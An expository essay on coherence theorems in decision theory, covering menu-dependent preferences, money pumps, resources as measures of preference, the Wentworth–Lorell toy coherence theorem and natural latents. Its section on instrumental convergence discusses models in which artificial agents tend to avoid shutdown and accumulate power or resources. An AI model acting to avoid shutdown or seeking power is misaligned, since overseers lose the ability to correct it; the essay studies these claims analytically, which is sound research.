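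Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because in Rome she would feel homesick, knowing she could have stayed home. Her preferences make sense, yet she would probably still prefer mountaineering to "home when the alternative is Rome", so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she is so relieved to avoid homesickness that she prefers "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. She passes the test, but the preference that lets her pass doesn't explain her cycle.

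These cases seem to show mainly that the test must divide the right outcome in two. For Mauricette that outcome is Rome, which is worse when she could have stayed at home. If she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, her ranking is consistent. Mamou anticipates this reply and objects that people would then have to check every such comparison. Three options, each labelled with its alternative, make six outcomes and 15 pairs, but a person can face only three of those pairs as real choices. Ten options make 4,005 pairs, of which only 45 are real choices.

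An observer therefore can't check most of these preferences by watching what someone does, and has to ask. If Herb sincerely answers that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and also reports the preferences he needs for every other comparison, he passes the test, as Filipović points out. People who lack such preferences can fail, but the test doesn't rule out any pattern of actual choices.

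Philip Pettit's *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991) starts from the properties that people desire. Mamou gives the example of John, who wants to see a film tonight but knows that going would disappoint his mother. John both wants and doesn't want to go, because going has one property he likes and another he dislikes. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* states the resulting rule that two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring about a quality must mean more than ranking those outcomes differently.

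That last condition makes the rule more demanding. If Maurice cares about cowardice, that should affect his other choices too, such as whether he speaks up when a friend is in trouble. Herb says he cares only about returns, and the other shares on offer don't affect what Fiat shares will earn. The rule therefore seems to distinguish Maurice from Herb.

Filipović replies with a second version of Herb, who thinks Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This Herb cites a property of the companies, not of the menu. But his mistake seems to be in his beliefs, because he can't coherently expect Fiat to earn more than Renault, Renault more than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen more than Fiat. Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement, so a Humean can fault this Herb without criticizing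 his desires.

A third Herb is harder to exclude. He simply dislikes certain pairings and would give up some of his return to avoid them. Filipović's general objection seems right here. If the agent's interests determine both which outcomes count as different and how they rank, the distinctions and the ranking are unlikely to conflict. Any rule based on what this Herb cares about must treat outcomes with different pairings as different.

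### Including everything relevant

Mamou thinks decision theory shouldn't have to settle the matter. A textbook problem about which colour of ball to bet on lists only the winnings, on the assumption that the person doesn't care about the colours themselves. Anyone who poses a decision problem is claiming that its description includes everything the agent finds relevant. Maurice can say either that his three original options are a complete description, in which case his preferences are irrational, or that the version with H₁ and H₂ is complete, in which case they are fine, but not both. We can then use decision theory to judge his preferences under the description he gives. A separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out, would determine which descriptions are acceptable.

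This stops people from switching descriptions when they get into trouble, much as Selten's measure requires analysts to fix their grouping in advance. But it doesn't exclude Herb, who can say from the start that the pairings are relevant to him. Filipović doubts that the missing theory could exclude him while respecting the agent's own view of what matters.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory needs very detailed outcomes. In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both were available each time. She would have looked for the drink she wanted if he had misplaced it, so she isn't indifferent, and no fixed ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both mornings. She chose tea on the second day because she had an important meeting and thought tea would make her less nervous. To fit both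 choices, a model's outcomes must include the meeting and the caffeine. To fit her choices on other mornings, they may also need to include how nice the coffee is, whether the milk is running low and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

Hausman replies in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that Thoma gives too much weight to a mere idealization. He takes her to mean that outcomes must be described in as much detail as possible, but her argument requires only that they include whatever could affect the choices a particular model covers. Hausman's own view is close to hers, since he says he has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer until he knows the time of day, the food and the weather.

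The example shows that judging coherence over natural variables can mislead us if we use too few of them. A sensible person looks incoherent when we use only "coffee" and "tea", even though both are ordinary categories. Caffeine and meetings are ordinary categories too, and the flatmate could find out about both without knowing how she ranks her drinks. Adding natural variables like these may be enough to make her choices look coherent, without any reference to menus.

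### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović concludes that every limit on splitting outcomes fails. Limits based on the agent's interests are too permissive, and limits that override those interests need a normative theory to justify them, which makes rationality more than a matter of consistency. He would keep outcomes coarse and describe them as things a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Outcomes can still differ because of their past, as $100 from a theft differs from $100 from a gift. But staying at home is the same outcome whatever the alternative, so Maurice's preferences form a cycle. Filipović accepts that they are rational anyway and gives up the idea that transitivity binds everyone in every situation.

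This approach has the advantage of keeping the connection with money pumps. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. A trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so the offer itself moves him from H₁ to H₂, and he pays a third time to go mountaineering. He has paid three times to get back to where he started, even though his detailed ranking was transitive throughout.

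Broome considers this sharp practice, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that transitivity should protect people from this kind of trade if it is to be of practical use. He seems right that it doesn't protect Maurice here. Money pumps support transitivity over things people can trade, but give little support to it over outcomes whose descriptions include the available options.

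A person with cyclic preferences can also avoid exploitation by changing how they choose. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he can take the first one he is offered and refuse to trade it. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violate the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had exploited them in this way.

His proposal needs a way to tell where transitivity applies, but he has so far only sketched one. He suggests that it may not apply when people rank options by different characteristics in different comparisons, and that in those cases we should judge a method of choosing by how well it performs. But Herb also uses different considerations in different comparisons. Unless we can identify the exceptions in advance, people can invent them as easily as they can invent menu labels.

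### Justifiers and natural variables

In a coherence test, justifiers and natural variables both give an analyst grounds for ignoring some details before looking at the agent's ranking, and both would probably exclude Herb's pairings. But a justifier is a difference between outcomes that can make it rational to prefer one of them, while a natural variable is useful for predicting other things about the world.

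A difference that helps with prediction is often also a good reason to treat two outcomes as different. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura discuss, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine is evidence that people use it at the house, which helps predict who else might turn up and is also a good reason to stay away.

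They can also give different results. Whether the train to Rome runs on alternating or direct current predicts a lot about its equipment and the substations along the line, but gives Maurice no reason to prefer either train. Conversely, an evening at home is physically much the same whatever he turned down, but cowardice may give him a reason to prefer one such evening to another. An ontology of objects, resources and physical macrostates would probably merge H₁ and H₂, so he would count as incoherent. One that included psychological variables might not, since a fear of seeming cowardly could help predict many of his choices. Pettit's properties are closer to natural variables in this respect, as are the natural properties that the philosopher David Lewis thought we should favour when working out what people believe and desire.

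An analyst can use natural variables without judging what people ought to want. If Herb fails the test, the analyst learns that no single ranking of shares and money predicts what he will buy. To conclude that Herb is making a mistake, the analyst must also claim that Herb shouldn't care which other shares he could have bought, and that claim is Broome's requirement of indifference.

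## Using resources to measure what an agent prefers

In most of the examples so far, we could tell that behavior was wasteful because the agent lost money. The diner's circle of toppings costs $3, and the trip around the bay costs $150. Wentworth argues that coherence theorems always need something that works like money, and that this assumption gives the theorems their content. A resource, in this sense, is something that helps with many goals and that an agent can spend to get other things. If Wentworth is right, resources are strong candidates for the variables in a coherence test.

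### The measuring stick of utility

Wentworth calls money a measuring stick of utility because it has two properties. First, amounts add across decisions, so a diner who pays $1 for one swap and $1 for another has spent $2. Second, more money is better, all else equal. Similarly, lengths measured with a ruler along a straight line add up, and a bigger number means a longer distance.

Given such a resource, we can infer preferences over everything else from spending. An agent that gives up money to move from Y to X prefers X to Y. Let U(t, m) be the diner's utility from having topping t and m dollars. The three swaps, at $1 each, require

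U(mushroom, m − 1) > U(pepperoni, m)
U(anchovy, m − 2) > U(mushroom, m − 1)
U(pepperoni, m − 3) > U(anchovy, m − 2).

Together these imply that U(pepperoni, m − 3) is greater than U(pepperoni, m), so the diner would rather have the same pizza and $3 less money. Either the diner has no utility function over toppings and money, or more money is not better for them. The argument assumes only that an extra dollar always helps, not that every dollar is worth the same.

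Wentworth concedes that the diner might still have a utility function over something else, such as the history of swaps. The assumption that more money is better, all else equal, can't rule this out. It compares outcomes that differ only in money, and two outcomes with the same complete history can't differ in money, so it never applies. A resource makes the test informative only if the analyst describes everything else coarsely enough that two outcomes can differ only in that resource.

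### A hospital budget

An agent's spending can reveal its preferences even if it doesn't care about money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines Robert, who runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his choices will fit a single price per life. He might fund everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and reject everything that costs more.

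Suppose instead that Robert's cardiology department spends $1 million on a treatment that saves one life, while his intensive care unit turns down a programme that would save four lives for $800,000. He is paying $1 million to save a life in one department while refusing to pay $200,000 per life in the other. If he cancels the treatment and funds the programme, he saves three more lives and has $200,000 left over.

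Robert may think a child's life is worth more than an older person's, in which case the total number of lives is the wrong measure. Yudkowsky replies that Robert's choices must still fit some consistent exchange rate between the two. Suppose the surgery department can use $100,000 to save either 2 children or 8 older patients, and Robert chooses the children. The emergency department has three programmes, each of which can use $100,000 to save either 1 child or 2 older patients, and Robert chooses the older patients in all three.

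| | Robert's choice | Alternative at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 children | 8 older patients |
| Emergency, three programmes | 6 older patients | 3 children |
| Total for $400,000 | 2 children, 6 older patients | 3 children, 8 older patients |

In surgery, Robert acts as if a child is worth at least four older patients, but in the emergency department he acts as if a child is worth at most two. Reversing all four choices would save more children and more older patients, so he is wasting lives whatever the right exchange rate is.

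An observer can infer a price per life that Robert never had in mind. If he funds everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and has no options in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Large projects also make the price harder to infer. Robert can't afford one that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

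The result also depends on how finely we sort the patients. Yudkowsky notes that Robert might value girls and boys differently, which would split the children into two groups. If every patient is a separate category, a reallocation that loses one patient to save five no longer counts as getting more of everything. Robert then fails the test only if he could have saved everyone he saved plus someone else.

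### Bacteria and rocks

Other resources can take the place of money. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, and trades all 8 apples for 2 more oranges. She then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she values apples at all, she has wasted 3 of them. For anyone who doubts that losing a penny matters, Yudkowsky points to the time spent moving pizza slices in a circle.

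Wentworth extends the idea to systems that never trade. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), he describes how the bacterium E. coli finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say that the cell gathers information and pursues goals, but they model it with systems of chemical equations that contain no goals. Wentworth wants a way to derive the goals from the equations.

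Energy could provide one. Suppose a cell could spend one more unit of energy on swimming and take in 3 more units of sugar, or spend it on the proteins that carry sugar through its membrane and take in 5 more. Moving a unit of energy from swimming to the proteins would gain 2 units of sugar without using more energy, so the cell would be making Robert's mistake. Wentworth expects natural selection to remove most such waste. If it does, we should be able to infer consistent relative values for the things a cell spends energy on from the trade-offs it makes. He presents this as a prediction that experiments could refute, and a refutation would teach us something about cells or about the theorems.

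Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, asks in what sense an E. coli approximates an expected-utility maximizer and a rock doesn't. He compares inferring an agent's probabilities and utilities from its trade-offs to inferring the probabilities of a stock's future values from option prices. A rock fits a utility function that assigns 1 to lying still, but we have no trade-offs from which to infer it. The rock warms up by day and cools at night, and the way it loses heat doesn't depend on what else the energy could be used for.

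An analyst still has to decide which outcomes the agent is using energy to achieve. A cell that gathers less sugar than it could may be avoiding a poison, but it will look wasteful if the analyst's list of outcomes includes sugar and leaves out poison.

### Why choose resources?

The main argument for using resources to measure preferences is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of goals. Energy, for example, helps with both building bridges and growing orchids. Wentworth therefore expects most systems that are good at achieving things to want energy, and expects systems that squander it to have less effect on the world. This would let an analyst assume that an agent prefers more energy to less without knowing its goals. The exact criteria for state abstraction, by contrast, require knowing the agent's rewards.

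The formal support is weaker than the intuition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a model by Alex Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them no more choices. Turner and colleagues then conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources, but the 2026 paper objects that they offer no extended argument for this.

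Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions than some earlier theorems, which build in detailed rules such as how resources spent in one region produce more resources later. He considers any finite tree of choices and chance events, and draws the agent's utility function at random without favouring any outcome. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. To rank them, we often need to know something about the agent's final goals. For example, we can't use "more is better" to choose between an option that leaves the agent with more energy and one that leaves it with more money.

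Convergence also disappears if we describe outcomes too finely. Suppose an agent in a deterministic world presses one of two buttons at every step, and its goals are drawn at random over complete histories of what it presses and sees. Each first press leads to the same number of possible histories, so neither is useful for more goals than the other, even if one of them disconnects both buttons from the rest of the world. The case for resources therefore depends on agents mostly caring about something coarser than complete histories.

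### What Shah and Wentworth agree on

Shah and Wentworth discussed this assumption in an online exchange about Yudkowsky's essay. Shah accepted that coherence theorems say something about an agent if there are resources, the agent has no preferences over how it uses them, and it cares about other things that the resources can affect. He objected that people make the resource assumption without stating or defending it. He said this had misled others, and himself, into thinking that simple axioms are enough to show that AI is dangerous.

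Wentworth replied that limited resources are everywhere, even for an E. coli. Shah agreed that for a particular system it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource, and that the theorems then have content. He still objected only to the abstract argument about any intelligent system. Wentworth called this "a fair answer" and said the two basically agreed, though he thought many of Shah's readers had come to think useful applications were rarer than they are.

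This agreement supports using resources to measure what bacteria, hospitals and existing computer programs prefer. To predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built, we would need a further argument that it will treat some resource only as a means to something else.

### Agents that care how they spend

Shah's condition that the agent has no preferences over how it uses resources often fails for people. As Grace points out, the traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back may have wanted the trip. A diner who enjoys tipping the waiter may pay for three swaps and feel no loss.

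Even when an agent treats a resource purely as a means, more of it isn't always better. Energy in an enemy's hands makes an agent worse off, so preferences have to be measured in resources the agent controls, and an analyst must first decide where the agent ends. The usefulness of money also depends on the agent's surroundings, since money would be useless to someone alone near another star.

### Markets that waste nothing

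Financial markets are a harder case. In an ideal market, traders have already taken every easy profit, so outsiders can't pump money out of it. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that he had therefore expected the market as a whole to have a utility function, but later learned that in general it doesn't.

In his example, a market starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and ends with 150 of each. It may exchange the two shares at one to one or at two to one, depending on the trades that led there. This can happen if some traders always keep two thirds of their wealth in Apple and the rest always keep two thirds in Google. If the groups are equally rich, the shares trade at one to one. If earlier trades have moved nearly all the wealth to the Apple group, an Apple share costs nearly two Google shares. The market's holdings are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over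 holdings fits both exchange rates.

In economics, a representative agent is an imaginary individual who could stand in for a whole population. Jackson and Yariv show in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that such an agent can inherit the structure of the population's preferences only under strong restrictions. For example, each person's utility must be linear in what they receive, so no one can enjoy a second slice of pizza less than the first.

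Wentworth at first concluded that a system can waste nothing and still lack a utility function. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competent traders would avoid path-dependent preferences because such preferences make traders pass up certain gains. Wentworth later accepted this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). His example there is two people who share a pizza and swap it only if both approve. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom.

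John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before, so both gain. They can keep signing such contracts until their joint choices fit one utility function.

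The argument assumes that the two can enforce the contract and expect the same offers. The post describes the argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and it doesn't supply the theorem whose absence Thornley pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems*. The argument shows that whether a market wastes anything depends on which options we count. A market that wastes nothing when traders can only swap shares may miss gains once they can also sign contracts about future trades.

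### Finding resources in an unfamiliar world

All these examples start with something we already recognize as a resource. Wentworth asks what we would do with a simulation of a world whose physics we had never seen. We would need a program that picks out the resources, ideally from the physics alone, without assuming which parts of the world are agents. He regards this as the main unsolved problem for the approach.

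His best guess is that resources are what link decisions that are otherwise nearly separate. Robert's departments are a good example. Surgery needn't know which patients the emergency department is treating, only how much money is left. Let bᵢ be the budget of department i, and vᵢ(bᵢ) the value of the best plan it can make with that amount. Robert wants to maximize

v₁(b₁) + v₂(b₂) + …, where b₁ + b₂ + … equals his total budget.

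If the last dollar did more good in surgery than in the emergency department, the hospital administrator could increase the total good by moving a dollar to surgery. At the best allocation, the last dollar therefore does equal good in every department that gets any money, setting aside the problem of large projects. An observer infers this shared value from the administrator's choices. The departments may involve thousands of details, but they affect one another only through this value.

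Strategy games have a similar structure. Over a long game, players can move their units anywhere and replace their buildings, so their stock of resources becomes their main limit.

Wentworth's sketch seems to capture something important about resources, but it needs more conditions. The weather links a family's decisions about heating to its decisions about clothes, and a single temperature may summarize the link, but the family can't use up the weather. An engineer's knowledge helps with many projects, but using it on one leaves just as much for the next. Wentworth also suggests that the ultimate resource is the set of actions open to the agent. That fits the idea of power, but it defines resources in terms of the agent, and the definition was supposed to help us find agents. He later looked for a solution in the effects that agents have on distant parts of the world.

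Some later work starts from survival instead of goals. *Instrumental convergence without agency* treats dependence on resources as a feature of anything that persists. *Three-path consilience for Dureon* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence isn't unique to rational agents. It derives conditions for persistence partly from the physics of dissipative structures, patterns that last only while energy flows through them.

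This approach could identify energy as a resource without mentioning anyone's preferences. But a candle flame is also a dissipative structure. It needs wax and burns longer with more of it, yet it never saves wax for a better use. To distinguish an E. coli from a flame, we would still have to show that the bacterium divides its energy between uses with little waste.

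## Judging coherence by effects on distant final states

Wentworth no longer focuses on resources. He still thinks future AI systems will probably use money and energy efficiently, because developers can easily measure waste of either and will train systems to avoid it. But he now prefers to restrict an agent's goals to states of the world at some distant final time, so that nothing earlier matters for its own sake. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), he and David Lorell prove that some behaviour is incoherent under this restriction, without mentioning money, trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent.

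### Working backwards from the end

The setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. A policy's choice can depend only on the current state and the time t. The process ends at time T, and each final state S has a value V[S, T]. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so the theorem excludes this case.

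We can work out how good an earlier state is from the states that come after it:

V[S, t] = the highest V[S′, t + 1] among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

An earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, illustrates this with a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is a multiple of 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Moves that would leave the range do nothing. Suppose the score is the final number. With one turn left, 31 is worth 94, because 3 × 31 + 1 = 94. With two turns left, 32 is also worth 94, because the player can subtract 1 to reach 31 and then make the same move.

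A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. The recursion has the same form whatever the final values are, so an analyst can use it without knowing what the agent wants.

### When only uniform values remain

Suppose that from each of two states at time t − 1, P and Q, the agent can reach either A or B. The policy goes to A from P but to B from Q. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V[A, t] ≥ V[B, t] and the second requires V[B, t] ≥ V[A, t], so the two values must be equal.

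Let FINAL(A, t) be the final state in which the policy ends up if it starts from A at time t. An optimal policy gets the best value it can, so the value of FINAL(A, t) is V[A, t], and likewise for B. This gives

V[FINAL(A, t), T] = V[FINAL(B, t), T].

If these are two different final states, they must be equally good. If the agent's choices require X and Y to be equally good, and also Y and Z, then X and Z must be equally good too. If these equalities connect every final state, the policy is optimal only for values that rate all final states equally.

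The converse also holds. If the equalities leave the final states in two or more separate groups, we can rank the groups to fit the agent's choices and number them in that order. The policy is then optimal for these non-uniform values. Such a ranking exists only if the preferences between groups don't form a cycle, so Wentworth and Lorell count any cycle as a further inconsistency. A cycle can force values to be equal even if the agent never faces the same pair twice. In the earlier post, for example, a system swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Each choice gives one inequality, and together they make all three values equal.

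The simplest policy that fails is never moving when the agent could go from any state to any other at each step. An agent that starts in state S could end up anywhere but ends up in S, so S must be one of the best final states. The same is true of every other state, so all of them must be equally good. A real rock passes because it has no other state to move to, so the analyst has to decide what options a system has before applying the theorem.

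The theorem's condition is easy to meet, because a policy satisfies it if even one final state can differ in value from the rest. An agent that moves aimlessly among 99 final states but always avoids a hundredth it could reach is optimal for values that make the hundredth worse. A more informative measure is how many different values an agent's choices allow.

Failing the test also doesn't mean that an agent does worse by its own lights. Consider again the person torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Suppose they keep whichever they have, even if the other comes with a dollar, but always accept a dollar on its own. If only their final possessions count, their choices require

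egg ≥ album + $1 ≥ album ≥ egg + $1 ≥ egg,

so all four must be equally good. No values that make a dollar worth having fit these choices, although nobody can drain this person's money. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* made a related objection, that the theorem assumes utilities over outcomes when coherence theorems are supposed to derive them from preferences. Wentworth replied that, in his view, optimizing some part of the world just means maximizing a utility function over it. That explains why he starts with utilities, but gives the person with the egg no reason to change.

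### Why nothing on the way may count

The proof depends on there being no reward at intermediate steps. If we may add rewards wherever we like, we can choose any policy and any values V[S, t], and make that policy optimal with those values. We simply give the policy's move from S to S′ a reward of

V[S, t] − V[S′, t + 1]

and give every other move a low enough reward that it does worse. This is Shah's construction again, spread over the steps of the process.

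Wentworth and Lorell compare rewards to electric charges. If we can place charges anywhere, we can produce any electric field, so no field is impossible. In a vacuum, which contains no charges, a field must satisfy much stricter equations, and we can check whether it does without knowing where the charges outside are. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does far from the things it cares about directly. If an agent's choices violate this restriction, we can still describe it as maximizing utility, but only by giving it goals that are mostly about the near future.

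Wentworth says the theorem extends to processes with occasional rewards before the end, provided there is plenty of "empty space" between them. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, use a similar idea to score policies rather than pass or fail them. They compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second puts random rewards on a random selection of moves and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. They count a policy as more coherent the more likely it is to come from the second method relative to the first. In small artificial processes, policies that often stayed in the same state were less likely to have come from the second method, which fits what the theorem implies about never moving.

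Many sensible agents care about what happens on the way to a final state. Steve Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & Corrigibility*, distinguishes preferences over future states from all other kinds. He objected to contrasting long-term planners with rocks, because someone may want both to get out of debt eventually and to always act with integrity. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximizing trader whenever the trader's choice is legal, and otherwise makes no trades. Suppose the program could make $100 in each of two situations, but only by fraud in the first. It ends up with $0 in the first and $100 in the second. If the final state records only money, the theorem requires $0 and $100 to be equally good, even though the program is good at making money within the law.

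### Paths that merge

The trading program's choices make sense again if the final state also records whether it broke the law. The level of description matters because the proof begins with two states that lead to the same pair of next states, so it applies only when different paths can reach the same state.

One reader illustrated this with a building that has a front door and a side door. A visitor can get from either door to prize room A or prize room B. If states record only where the visitor is, then going to A from the front door and to B from the side door requires the two rooms to be equally good. Now suppose that states also record the route, and that the visitor gets 3 extra points for walking straight ahead, which leads from the front door to A and from the side door to B. If the prize in A is worth 5 points and the prize in B is worth 4, the totals are:

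| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| From the front door | 8 | 4 |
| From the side door | 5 | 7 |

The best policy is now to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" have become different states, so the two paths never meet and the contradiction disappears.

Byrnes made the general point in the discussion that restricting values to final states rules out nothing when only one path leads to each final state. This happens when a process always starts in the same state and branches like a tree. We can then infer everything the agent did from the final state, so we can explain any path as the way to reach the state where it ended. We can also explain a whole policy this way, by giving a final state a higher score the less often the path to it departs from the policy.

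With language models, researchers often treat the text so far as the state and adding the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. A given text can be built token by token in only one way, so different paths never lead to the same state. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noted that every language model therefore counts as coherent, and found this unsatisfying. They suggested using natural abstractions or the model's picture of the world as the states instead. Two differently worded conversations that lead to the same booked flight could then end in the same state.

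### Physics and the history ledger

A complete physical description of the world has the same problem as a complete text. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the full microstate at one time fixes the full microstate at every earlier time, and two different histories can't end in the same microstate. An agent's decisions are physical events that leave traces in its brain or circuits and in the air around it. Every policy can therefore pass a coherence test that treats the final state as a microstate.

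Byrnes gives the example of someone who prefers never to use their little finger. In principle, we could restate this as a preference about the exact speeds of a vast number of air molecules on January 1, 2050. He considers this an irrelevant technicality, because different paths can lead to final states that no one could tell apart by measurement. Wentworth adds that the theorem assumes an agent that observes the entire state at every step, but no real agent can observe a microstate.

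Paths therefore merge only in a description that leaves things out, and Byrnes uses the example of a ledger to ask which parts of the past the description may keep. Suppose someone cares about what a history ledger will contain on January 1, 2050. They can do whatever they like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it, so many paths lead to the same final ledger. If nobody could ever tamper with the ledger, Byrnes would say that this person really cares about the path, and that the ledger is just a way of giving an agent such preferences. By this standard, Ngo's author, who wants someone to read the book every year for a thousand years, has a goal about the path, because a variable that is true only if someone did read it every year is a ledger that nobody can tamper with.

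A description can leave out too much detail, because the theorem also requires the current state and action to determine the next state. Suppose we record only which room a visitor is in, but only some visitors have a key to the next room. The same action can then have different results from the same recorded state. The description has to be coarse enough for paths to merge, but detailed enough to predict what happens next. Temperature often meets both requirements. Two identical cups of tea at 60°C will cool at about the same rate in the same room, whether someone heated them in a kettle or a microwave.

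### Uncertainty

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. They say it would be easy to allow actions with slightly random results. Uncertainty about the current state is much harder to add, and it breaks the proof, because we can no longer give each earlier state a value and assume that the agent acts on it. Suppose a poster at the front door says that the best prize is in room A, and another at the side door says that it is in room B. A visitor who believes whichever poster they see will choose a different room depending on which door they use, even though they only want the best prize. Agents may also act just to store information for later, as when someone writes a note to themselves.

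The authors would like to derive both an agent's probabilities and its values from its choices, as Savage did, but the theorem derives no probabilities. It extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If an agent always gets within a small amount ε of the best value, an inconsistent choice between A and B implies only that their values differ by at most ε, not that they are equal. These differences can add up, so the options at the two ends of a long chain of inconsistent choices may still differ greatly in value.

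### Does the theorem need only space and time?

The same reader who objected to assuming utilities also thought the theorem implicitly relies on some interesting set of resources. Wentworth disagreed, saying that it needs only a notion of space and time in which things can be far away, which he called "a much weaker ontological assumption" than a notion of resources.

He is right that the proof doesn't use resources. If the final state records only toppings, the diner's cycle of swaps makes all three equally good. But calling the diner wasteful requires the assumption that more money is better. We can therefore use the theorem to find contradictions without a resource, but not to show that an agent has paid too much.

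The theorem also makes no use of space, since its final state covers the whole process. In a 2025 online discussion of what makes one system closer to a utility maximizer than another, Wentworth said that he usually imagines agents with goals that are distant in both space and time, but that the theorem "(somewhat)" justifies only the distance in time. A date alone doesn't define a final state, because someone still has to decide whether two worlds on January 1, 2050, count as the same if they differ only in a few air molecules, or only in what one person remembers. The reader argued that the freedom to make this choice lets us describe any system as optimizing something far away, which led to a dispute over whether some ways of encoding the world are privileged.

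Distance may still help with this choice. Decades later and thousands of miles away, nobody could measure most details of how someone acted, so a description limited to what is still measurable there would treat many paths as the same, without reference to the agent's goals. Some paths would remain distinguishable because letters and archives can carry details of what people did across that distance.

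## A mathematical test for natural variables

Most details of a system don't affect what happens far away from it, but a few do. Wentworth thinks this difference could make some variables natural regardless of human taste. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. Anyone making that prediction needs the angle, whatever they want the gearbox for.

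### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts from the same world. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that is relevant far away.
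- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He regards the first two as empirical claims and hopes to prove theorems about the third. They can fail separately. For example, the world might have good summaries that no human language has a word for. A coherence test could then use natural variables, but they wouldn't include pizza toppings.

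Chaos is one reason to expect abstractability. Suppose some balls bounce around in a box without losing energy. A tiny uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision, until an observer knows only the quantities that never change: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. These are also the quantities we need for the ideal gas law.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent variable Λ natural for two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

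The first is mediation. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy. We can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The approximate version requires only that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε, where H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see X₁. This uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

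Each condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ itself mediates, but we usually can't work it out from X₂. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant but doesn't explain any connection between the observations. Many pairs of observations have no variable that meets both conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between two observations, X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent once we know Λ. Suppose also that R is redundant, meaning that we can work it out from either observation alone. If some value of Λ left two values of R possible, say red and blue, then X₁ and X₂ could each indicate either color. Since they are independent given Λ, X₁ would sometimes indicate red while X₂ indicated blue. That can't happen, because both observations always give the same value of R. So each value of Λ allows only one value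 of R.

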